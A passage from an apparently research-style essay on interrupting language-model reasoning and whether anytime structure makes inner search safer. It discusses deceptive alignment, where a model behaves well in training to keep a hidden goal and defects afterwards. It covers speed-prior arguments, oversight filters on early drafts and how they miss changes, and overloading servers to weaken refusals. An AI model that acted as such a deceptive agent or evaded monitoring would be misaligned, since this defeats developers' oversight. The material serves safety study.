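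How well the original model handles interruption depends on the task. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, it scored 60.3% when forced to answer after 4,000 tokens, compared with 79.5% at the largest budget. Guessing scores 25%, so the interrupted model kept about 65% of its full-budget gain over guessing. On AIME, it kept only 12% of its final accuracy when interrupted at the same point.

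### Three kinds of interruption

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested models with no specific training for interruption. Their main experiments used three open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, on maths and programming problems. They interrupted each response at points between 10% and 90% of its full reasoning length. They mostly couldn't test commercial models because the interfaces don't let users intervene in the reasoning.

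In a *hard interrupt*, the researchers ended the reasoning and demanded an answer. Accuracy was generally higher the later they interrupted, and they describe the models as "almost like anytime models". One exception was Magistral, the third model, which did slightly better on programming when stopped late than when allowed to finish. A cut at 30% of the full length gives hard problems more tokens than easy ones, which a real deadline wouldn't do, but Wu and colleagues found similar trends with cuts at fixed token counts.

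The models didn't always stop reasoning when interrupted, though. After early interruptions on hard problems, their answers were sometimes ten times as long as usual because they continued reasoning in the answer. Wu and colleagues call this *reasoning leakage*. When told to write code immediately, models reasoned in the code's comments. In one example, a small model had to give a person's age at once. It answered 12, then worked through the problem and gave the correct answer, 24. If the test allows the longer response, the score attributed to the interrupted reasoning also reflects work done after the interruption.

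A length penalty can also encourage a model to move its reasoning into its answer. In early versions of their training, Bondarenko and colleagues penalised only the tokens in the reasoning section, and the model learned to close that section quickly and reason in its answer. They solved this by penalising the length of the whole response. This leakage also depends on the model and the instructions. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that two smaller models reasoned in their answers after their reasoning was cut short early, while GPT-OSS-20B gave only an answer when instructed to do so.

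In a *soft interrupt*, the researchers asked the model to hurry but let it continue. Accuracy held up on easy problems but fell by up to 30% on hard ones. Much of the loss came from what they call *panic*, where the model ends its reasoning almost immediately and gives a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B did this on 13.1% of AIME problems when prompted to reason in very short notes from the start, compared with 3.8% under the normal prompt.

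The largest losses, up to 60%, came from a third kind of interruption, which changed the problem, for instance by correcting a number. Models often treated the correction as doubtful and continued with the old problem. These losses reflect a failure to use new information, so they are weak evidence about whether the models' partial answers are usable.

Most of these tests score an answer as right or wrong. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) also cuts reasoning short on planning tasks, such as trip itineraries, and scores the share of constraints the plan meets. Unlike a maths problem with one right answer, these tasks can show gradual improvement within a single run.

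### What an unchanged answer means

Suppose a model gives the same answer after 40% of its reasoning as it does at the end. It may have worked out the answer by then, or it may have had the answer before it wrote anything, in which case none of the text mattered. The difference is unimportant to a user who only wants to stop the model early, but it matters a lot to anyone who treats the text as a record of how the model reached its answer.

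Removing all the reasoning helps separate the two cases. On AMC, another maths competition, Jayabahu and Adeleke found that answers forced when the model's confidence became high were right 86% of the time, compared with only 16% for answers forced with no reasoning at all. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the early text. On easier problems, their confidence measure was misleading because it checked only the first token of the right answer, which a model can often guess from the usual format of answers. In at least 93% of the easy cases they examined, neither the right answer nor the model's eventual answer had appeared in the text when confidence became high.

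Later text may also matter without changing the answer. If the bridge in the courier example had been open, checking it would have left the route unchanged, but the check would still have been the only protection against a closed bridge. Researchers could test whether later reasoning can correct mistakes by inserting an error into the early text and seeing whether the model fixes it. A truncation test on problems that the model gets right from the start would not reveal this ability.

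Later reasoning often changes answers, sometimes for the worse. On Jayabahu and Adeleke's development problems, continuing past the best stopping point turned a right answer wrong in 21.0% of cases and a wrong one right in 5.1%. Some of this may be chance, because these models choose tokens partly at random. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) finds that when models are trained to write longer responses, their most common answer is right more often, but their individual answers vary more. Researchers therefore need to compare many samples from before and after a cut, because a single answer from each point is poor evidence.

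### From written reasoning to hidden computation

The earlier points about time costs, random deadlines and forced exits apply to both tokens and loops. But the good results of interrupting text may not carry over to loops, because text keeps everything the model has written. If the model finds a good answer early and then moves away from it, the answer is still in the text, and a careful enough reader could recover it. Qi and colleagues use this to argue that with an ideal reader, more text never makes the expected answer worse. A looped network replaces its state at every step and can lose an answer permanently, as happened with Shapiro's chain of names when it ran too long.

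Other models can also read the text. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a separate model read the unfinished reasoning of seven others and answered for them. Its answers were 8.4 points more accurate than the original models' forced answers after 500 tokens, and 3.2 points more accurate after 2,000. The reader may have solved part of the problem itself, as a powerful probe can. Still, no other model can read a looped network's state without special training.

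A penalty on tokens also doesn't penalize the computation inside each token. A model could respond by writing less and doing more of its work internally, for example by running a search before it writes the first word. The small model with the fixed penalty per token evidently couldn't make up for its missing text this way, since its accuracy fell so far. The model that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained with an 8,000-token cap is harder to interpret. On the GPQA science questions, it wrote 4,560 tokens on average, compared with 11,150 for the original, and lost only 2.2 points at the largest budget. It may have dropped redundant text or moved some of the work into its hidden states, but we can't tell which from response lengths and accuracy alone.

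## Would anytime structure make an inner search safer?

An inner search needs a criterion for choosing among its candidates. This criterion emerges from training with the rest of the network, rather than being written by developers. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) warned that the criterion might differ from the training objective. Training selects a model for its outputs, and many different goals can produce the same good outputs on the training data.

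One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose inner search maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest source of dust is the floor, so the robot cleans well. After deployment, it might find that the soil in a potted plant is a better source.

Hubinger and colleagues consider *deceptive alignment*, in which a model performs well in training only as a means to some other goal, especially dangerous. They give three conditions for it: the model must have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, have some idea of what training selects for, and expect that training will eventually stop changing it.

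They illustrate this with an agent that can walk to corner A or corner B of a small grid. Training rewards A, but the agent's inner search scores plans by how often they visit B. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after episodes one and two. If the agent goes to B during training, its goal changes to A, so it visits B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and can visit B in the other three.

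### The argument from speed

Deception takes extra computation. A deceptive agent has to work out what training rewards, conclude that complying serves its own goal, and check whether training is over. An agent that already aims for what training rewards can skip these steps. *Open question* (Christiano, 2018) applies this argument to Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. If part of a circuit reasons about whether to predict well, a smaller circuit could replace that reasoning with the answer "yes". Christiano therefore suspected that the smallest circuit for a task never contains a deceptive search.

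A preference for fast programs is known as a *speed prior*, and halting penalties are one practical way to create one. Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, suggests early exits and a scheme similar to PonderNet. Colognese prefers a penalty on average computation to a cap on the maximum. Suppose the cap is ten steps, half the inputs need all ten, and the other half need three. A model that spends two extra steps on deception for each three-step input stays within the cap, but its average rises from 6.5 steps to 7.5, which would increase a penalty on the average.

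Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, discusses a similar hope about honest answers, which Christiano and others had raised. A model asked a question might look up the answer in its own picture of the world, or it might work out what a human would believe and report that. Simulating a human's beliefs seems like much more work, so a time penalty might favour the honest model.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gives a rough estimate of how much computation deception would add in a network that performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the network takes ten steps to conclude that it should do well in training, that is 0.1% of the computation. Deception also allows the model to have a simpler goal, which Carlsmith estimates saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith guesses that the extra computation matters more, but adds that both effects could easily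 be lost in the noise.

Most halting penalties are too coarse to register extra reasoning that takes 0.1% of the computation. In a network with four loops, that is 0.004 of a loop, and the penalty doesn't change if the answer is still ready by the end of the same loop. An ordinary transformer runs all its layers on every token, so it saves no computation by finishing its reasoning early. The extra reasoning might still make its answers slightly worse by using capacity that the task needs.

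Carlsmith thinks a model would need more computation to look for a safe moment to stop complying than to decide to comply, especially if developers set traps. The model would also have to repeat that search, whereas it could store the conclusion "do well in training" and reuse it. Memory between episodes weakens the speed argument because it lets the model reuse such conclusions.

### Why speed may not be enough

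Hubinger and colleagues argue that a time penalty has two opposing effects. It discourages inner search, because applying a rule worked out during training is faster than searching. But if a search develops anyway, the penalty favours goals that are easy to calculate with, even if they only approximate the training objective. In their comparison with evolution, a child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Avoiding pain leads to the same behaviour with far less thought.

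The dust-collecting robot has a goal of this kind. It doesn't need to reason about its training, so a smaller circuit would have no extra reasoning to skip. In a comment on the 2018 post, Christiano agreed that the argument plausibly covers only models that do well in training as a means to something else.

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that even the smallest circuit for a task could be deceptive. Suppose the smallest circuit that does well on average over some collection of tasks works by learning. For each task, it searches for a model that fits the examples, then runs it. Suppose also that the model it finds for one of the tasks is deceptive. Now suppose we combine the collection into a single task that begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random. Doing well on the combined task means doing well on average over the collection, so the same circuit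 is the smallest for both. It behaves deceptively whenever the draw picks the task with the deceptive model.

The argument relies on the fact that the fastest search may not find the fastest model. For example, a programmer with ten minutes to write a sorting routine will probably write a slow one. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee", because choosing an inner search for its speed doesn't guarantee that it will choose fast models.

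A commenter objected that the smallest circuit might not search at all, because it could store a good policy for each task. Hubinger answered that a table of policies grows with every task, while a learning algorithm does not. If each stored policy takes 1,000 gates and a learner takes a million, the learner is smaller once there are more than 1,000 tasks. Another commenter noted that the proof uses no special property of deception, so it applies to any other behaviour the circuit shows on one of the tasks. The result is therefore conditional, and it doesn't establish how likely a deceptive model is.

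Christiano later accepted this as a reasonably convincing counterexample, but did not give up on penalising computation. If a safe form of search were competitive, evaluators who understood its advantages could reward models for using it internally too.

Christiano has also observed that a selection process that weakly penalises running time can favour a program whose inner search penalises it more strongly. Suppose the selection process scores a program by adding its length in bits to a penalty for its running time. A direct solution is 100 bits long and takes 2⁴⁰ steps. A brute-force search program can be very short, but it has to try about 2¹⁰⁰ candidates for up to 2⁴⁰ steps each, or 2¹⁴⁰ steps in total.

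If each doubling of running time counts as one bit, the direct solution scores 140 and the search scores 140 plus its own length, so the direct solution wins. If each doubling counts as only half a bit, the direct solution scores 120 and the search scores 70 plus its own length, so the search probably wins. To find the solution in that time, the search has to try short, fast candidates first, so it weighs speed more heavily than the outer selection does. The calculation applies to programs of any length, so it doesn't predict what a ponder cost would do in a looped network, which has a fixed number of parameters.

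### The order of computation

These arguments concern how much computation deception takes, but the answer a model returns when stopped depends on the order of its computation. Christiano and Hubinger count the gates in a circuit and don't specify that order. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the model decides to comply before it starts on the task. Such a model would have no considered answer if stopped during the first ten steps. If stopped later, it would return a weaker version of the compliant answer, and its early answers wouldn't reveal its goal.

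The anonymous post *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) makes the order explicit by writing three kinds of model as short programs. All three use the same search routine, which is meant to keep the best action found so far.

- The honest program starts with a goal close to the training objective and searches for actions that achieve it.
- The fast deceptive program first checks whether it is still in training. If so, it searches with the same goal as the honest program, and otherwise with its own.
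- The simple deceptive program always searches with its own goal, and has to rediscover each time that it needs to pass training first.

Stopping the fast deceptive program during training would reveal nothing, because once its search has begun, its best action so far is the same as the honest program's. Only the simple deceptive program might return an action that openly serves its own goal, if it were stopped before it had considered the consequences for its training. The post argues that a speed prior works best against the simple deceptive program, because that program repeats so much reasoning. The fast deceptive program is only slightly slower than the honest one. Interruption would therefore reveal most about the kind of deception that speed pressure already discourages most.

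The grid example shows how an early answer could expose a goal. Suppose the agent plans by looking one episode ahead, then two, and so on, up to five. The table gives the most visits to B the agent can expect, depending on where it goes first.

| Episodes considered | Visits if it goes to B first | Visits if it goes to A first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | tie |
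| 4 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | A |

If someone stops this agent after it has considered one episode, it goes to B, but if it completes the full search, it goes to A and looks aligned. An interruption during a test would therefore warn the developers, but the same interruption in real use would cause the behaviour they want to prevent. Interrupting a model could also have a good outcome. If a model first recalls the facts and then works out what a human would believe, stopping it early gives the honest answer.

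The order can also be reversed. Hubinger and colleagues describe a misaligned model that knows a simple way to reach its goal, which happens to be what the developers want, and could discover a more complicated way that is harmful. The model behaves well until it has run long enough to find the harmful one. Stopping it early would keep it harmless, but a test with short runs would miss the danger.

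A model might also draft an answer and then check it for harm, just as the courier's planner checked whether each street was open. If someone stops the model before the check, the draft goes out unchecked. The table below compares these cases.

| What the model does last | Answer if stopped early | Answer if it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts its answer to what training rewards | Serves its own goal | Looks aligned |
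| Checks its answer for harm | May be harmful | Harmless |
| Finds a complicated harmful plan | Harmless | Harmful |
| Improves a plan after settling on a goal | Weaker version of the same plan | Finished plan |

In the first two rows, a bad early answer gives way to a good final one, so an interruption test alone can't distinguish a deceptive model from a well-meaning one that checks its work. A further test could separate them by changing the evidence that the model is in training while keeping the request and the number of steps the same. A model that checks for harm should still correct itself, while a deceptive model might stop.

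### Training the early answers

All of this can change if training also scores early answers. In the grid example, training would then correct an agent that chose B after considering one episode. The agent might learn to consider its training sooner, so its early answers would no longer reveal its goal, or it might learn the quick rule "go to A".

The quick rule could make the agent safer. Carlsmith notes that once a stored rule produces good behaviour, training may keep the rule and remove the goal that led to it. But the goal could also survive, and a longer search could override the rule after training ends.

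Per-step training could affect a safety check in the same way. The network might recognise harmful requests sooner, which would be a real improvement, or it might learn to refuse whenever certain words appear. That rule would make early answers look safer on a set of harmful requests, but the network would also refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process.

Early answers are therefore most likely to reveal a hidden goal at steps that training has not scored. But a strange answer at those steps may only mean that the readout can't decode the state. Networks like Huginn are the best candidates for this test because developers rarely train them to stop after one or two steps, yet they can still give usable answers at that point.

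One advantage of interruption as a test is that a looped network can't prepare for the first one, because its state after two steps is the same whether or not someone is about to stop it. This matters because Hubinger and colleagues list a difference in running time between training and testing among the clues a deceptive model could use to infer that training is over. The network could still detect the interruption later, because the tokens it had already produced would be worse. LoopFormer receives its budget as an input, so it would have this information from the start.

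Colognese raises a different problem, which is that a deceptive model might sabotage its early stages to get more time, for instance by leaving out a key detail until it has worked out everything else. Its performance would then jump at the end, like that of a one-shot procedure. But computing parity produces the same late jump without any deception, so the jump is poor evidence of sabotage.

### Ouro's refusals after each loop

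The arguments so far are theoretical, but Zhu and colleagues measured how a looped model's safety changes from step to step. They ran Ouro with one to eight loops on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 prohibited categories. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses that score 5.

Both sizes of Ouro gave less harmful responses as the number of loops increased. The improvement continued through loops five to eight, although the models had finished their training with four. With four loops, the smaller reasoning model gave three harmful responses out of 330 (0.9%) and the larger one gave one (0.3%), a difference that could easily be chance. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary reasoning model, also had a rate of 0.9%.

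Ouro's ability to write useful text also changes with the number of loops. An incoherent response can't help anyone do harm, so the poor quality of its text after one loop should make Ouro look safer at that point. The safety improvement from one to four loops goes against this bias, which makes it more convincing. Beyond four loops, the models' accuracy falls, so some of the further improvement may come from less capable responses instead of better judgement.

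The test has other limits. It relies on a single automated judge, and a response that improves from 5 to 4 counts as a success even though it may still be harmful. The base models could write only 128 tokens, so the judge never saw any harmful detail that might have come later. All the prompts are harmful, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

Zhu and colleagues also recorded the smaller model's internal state before it responded to 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, all beginning "How to". They took the state at the last token of each question and plotted these states along the directions in which they varied most. With more loops, the harmful and harmless questions formed more distinct groups. Most of the unsafe responses came from questions near the boundary between the groups.

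This suggests that Ouro needs several loops to recognise some harmful requests, but it is only a correlation. The results are consistent with Ouro either checking for harm late or getting better at everything with each loop. The experiment studied refusal. It didn't involve a hidden goal or test whether Ouro behaves differently when it appears to be in training, so it provides no direct evidence about deception.

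### Using early answers for oversight

Zhu and colleagues suggest using Ouro's early answers to catch harmful text before a user sees it. An early loop drafts several tokens, and the full model then accepts or replaces them. This method, called *speculative decoding*, can also save time. Meanwhile, a safety filter reads the draft and can stop the response. They argue that the early output is a "reliable proxy" for the final one.

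Their own results make this doubtful as a general claim. An early answer can't be a reliable proxy for the final one on tasks where later loops often change it, as they did on the pairs of Quora questions. Early and final answers may agree much more often on ordinary text, so developers would have to measure agreement on the kind of responses they want to filter.

A filter that reads only drafts also misses the full model's changes. If the full model replaces 5% of the tokens, a 200-token response contains about ten that the filter never checked. One of those replacements could remove a "not" or change a quantity in a recipe. If a harmful plan appears only in the last loop, the draft may look harmless. The filter therefore has to read the final text too, and the main benefit of reading the draft is an earlier warning.

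Comparing the two versions might reveal more than reading either alone, because a harmful draft followed by a harmless answer could be a sign of deception. But Ouro's results on HEx-PHI suggest that innocent changes of this kind also occur, and they might be common in honest models. Suppose one response in 1,000 comes from a deceptive process and always shows this change, and 5% of the others show it too. The comparison would then flag about 51 responses per 1,000, only one of them deceptive. It would therefore be more useful for choosing cases to investigate than for blocking responses automatically.

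### Running a model on less computation

Giving a model less computation than it had in training can remove its caution before it removes its ability to do harm. Ouro's refusals got worse with fewer loops, and the Sokoban agents sometimes made irreversible pushes when they had too little time to plan. A weaker search is also less likely to find an elaborate harmful plan, so reducing computation is cautious if the harmful plan comes last in the search.

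A server that runs fewer loops when it is busy could also create a security problem, even if the model is not deceptive. If the model refuses less often with fewer loops, someone who wants a harmful answer has a reason to send requests at busy times or to overload the server deliberately.

Extra computation isn't a safe default either. Beyond four loops, Ouro became less harmful but also less accurate, and a model with a harmful goal might use the extra steps to find a better plan for achieving it. Developers therefore have to test refusals and accuracy at every number of steps the system may use, including the shortest run used when servers are busy.

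Developers can also decide in advance what an interrupted system should do. A language model could return a refusal or a request for more time, much like the null reaction of Dean and Boddy's planner. A robot's safe reaction might be to stop, if stopping is harmless. They can also reserve time for a separate safety filter after the model stops, so that an interruption shortens the search without skipping the check.
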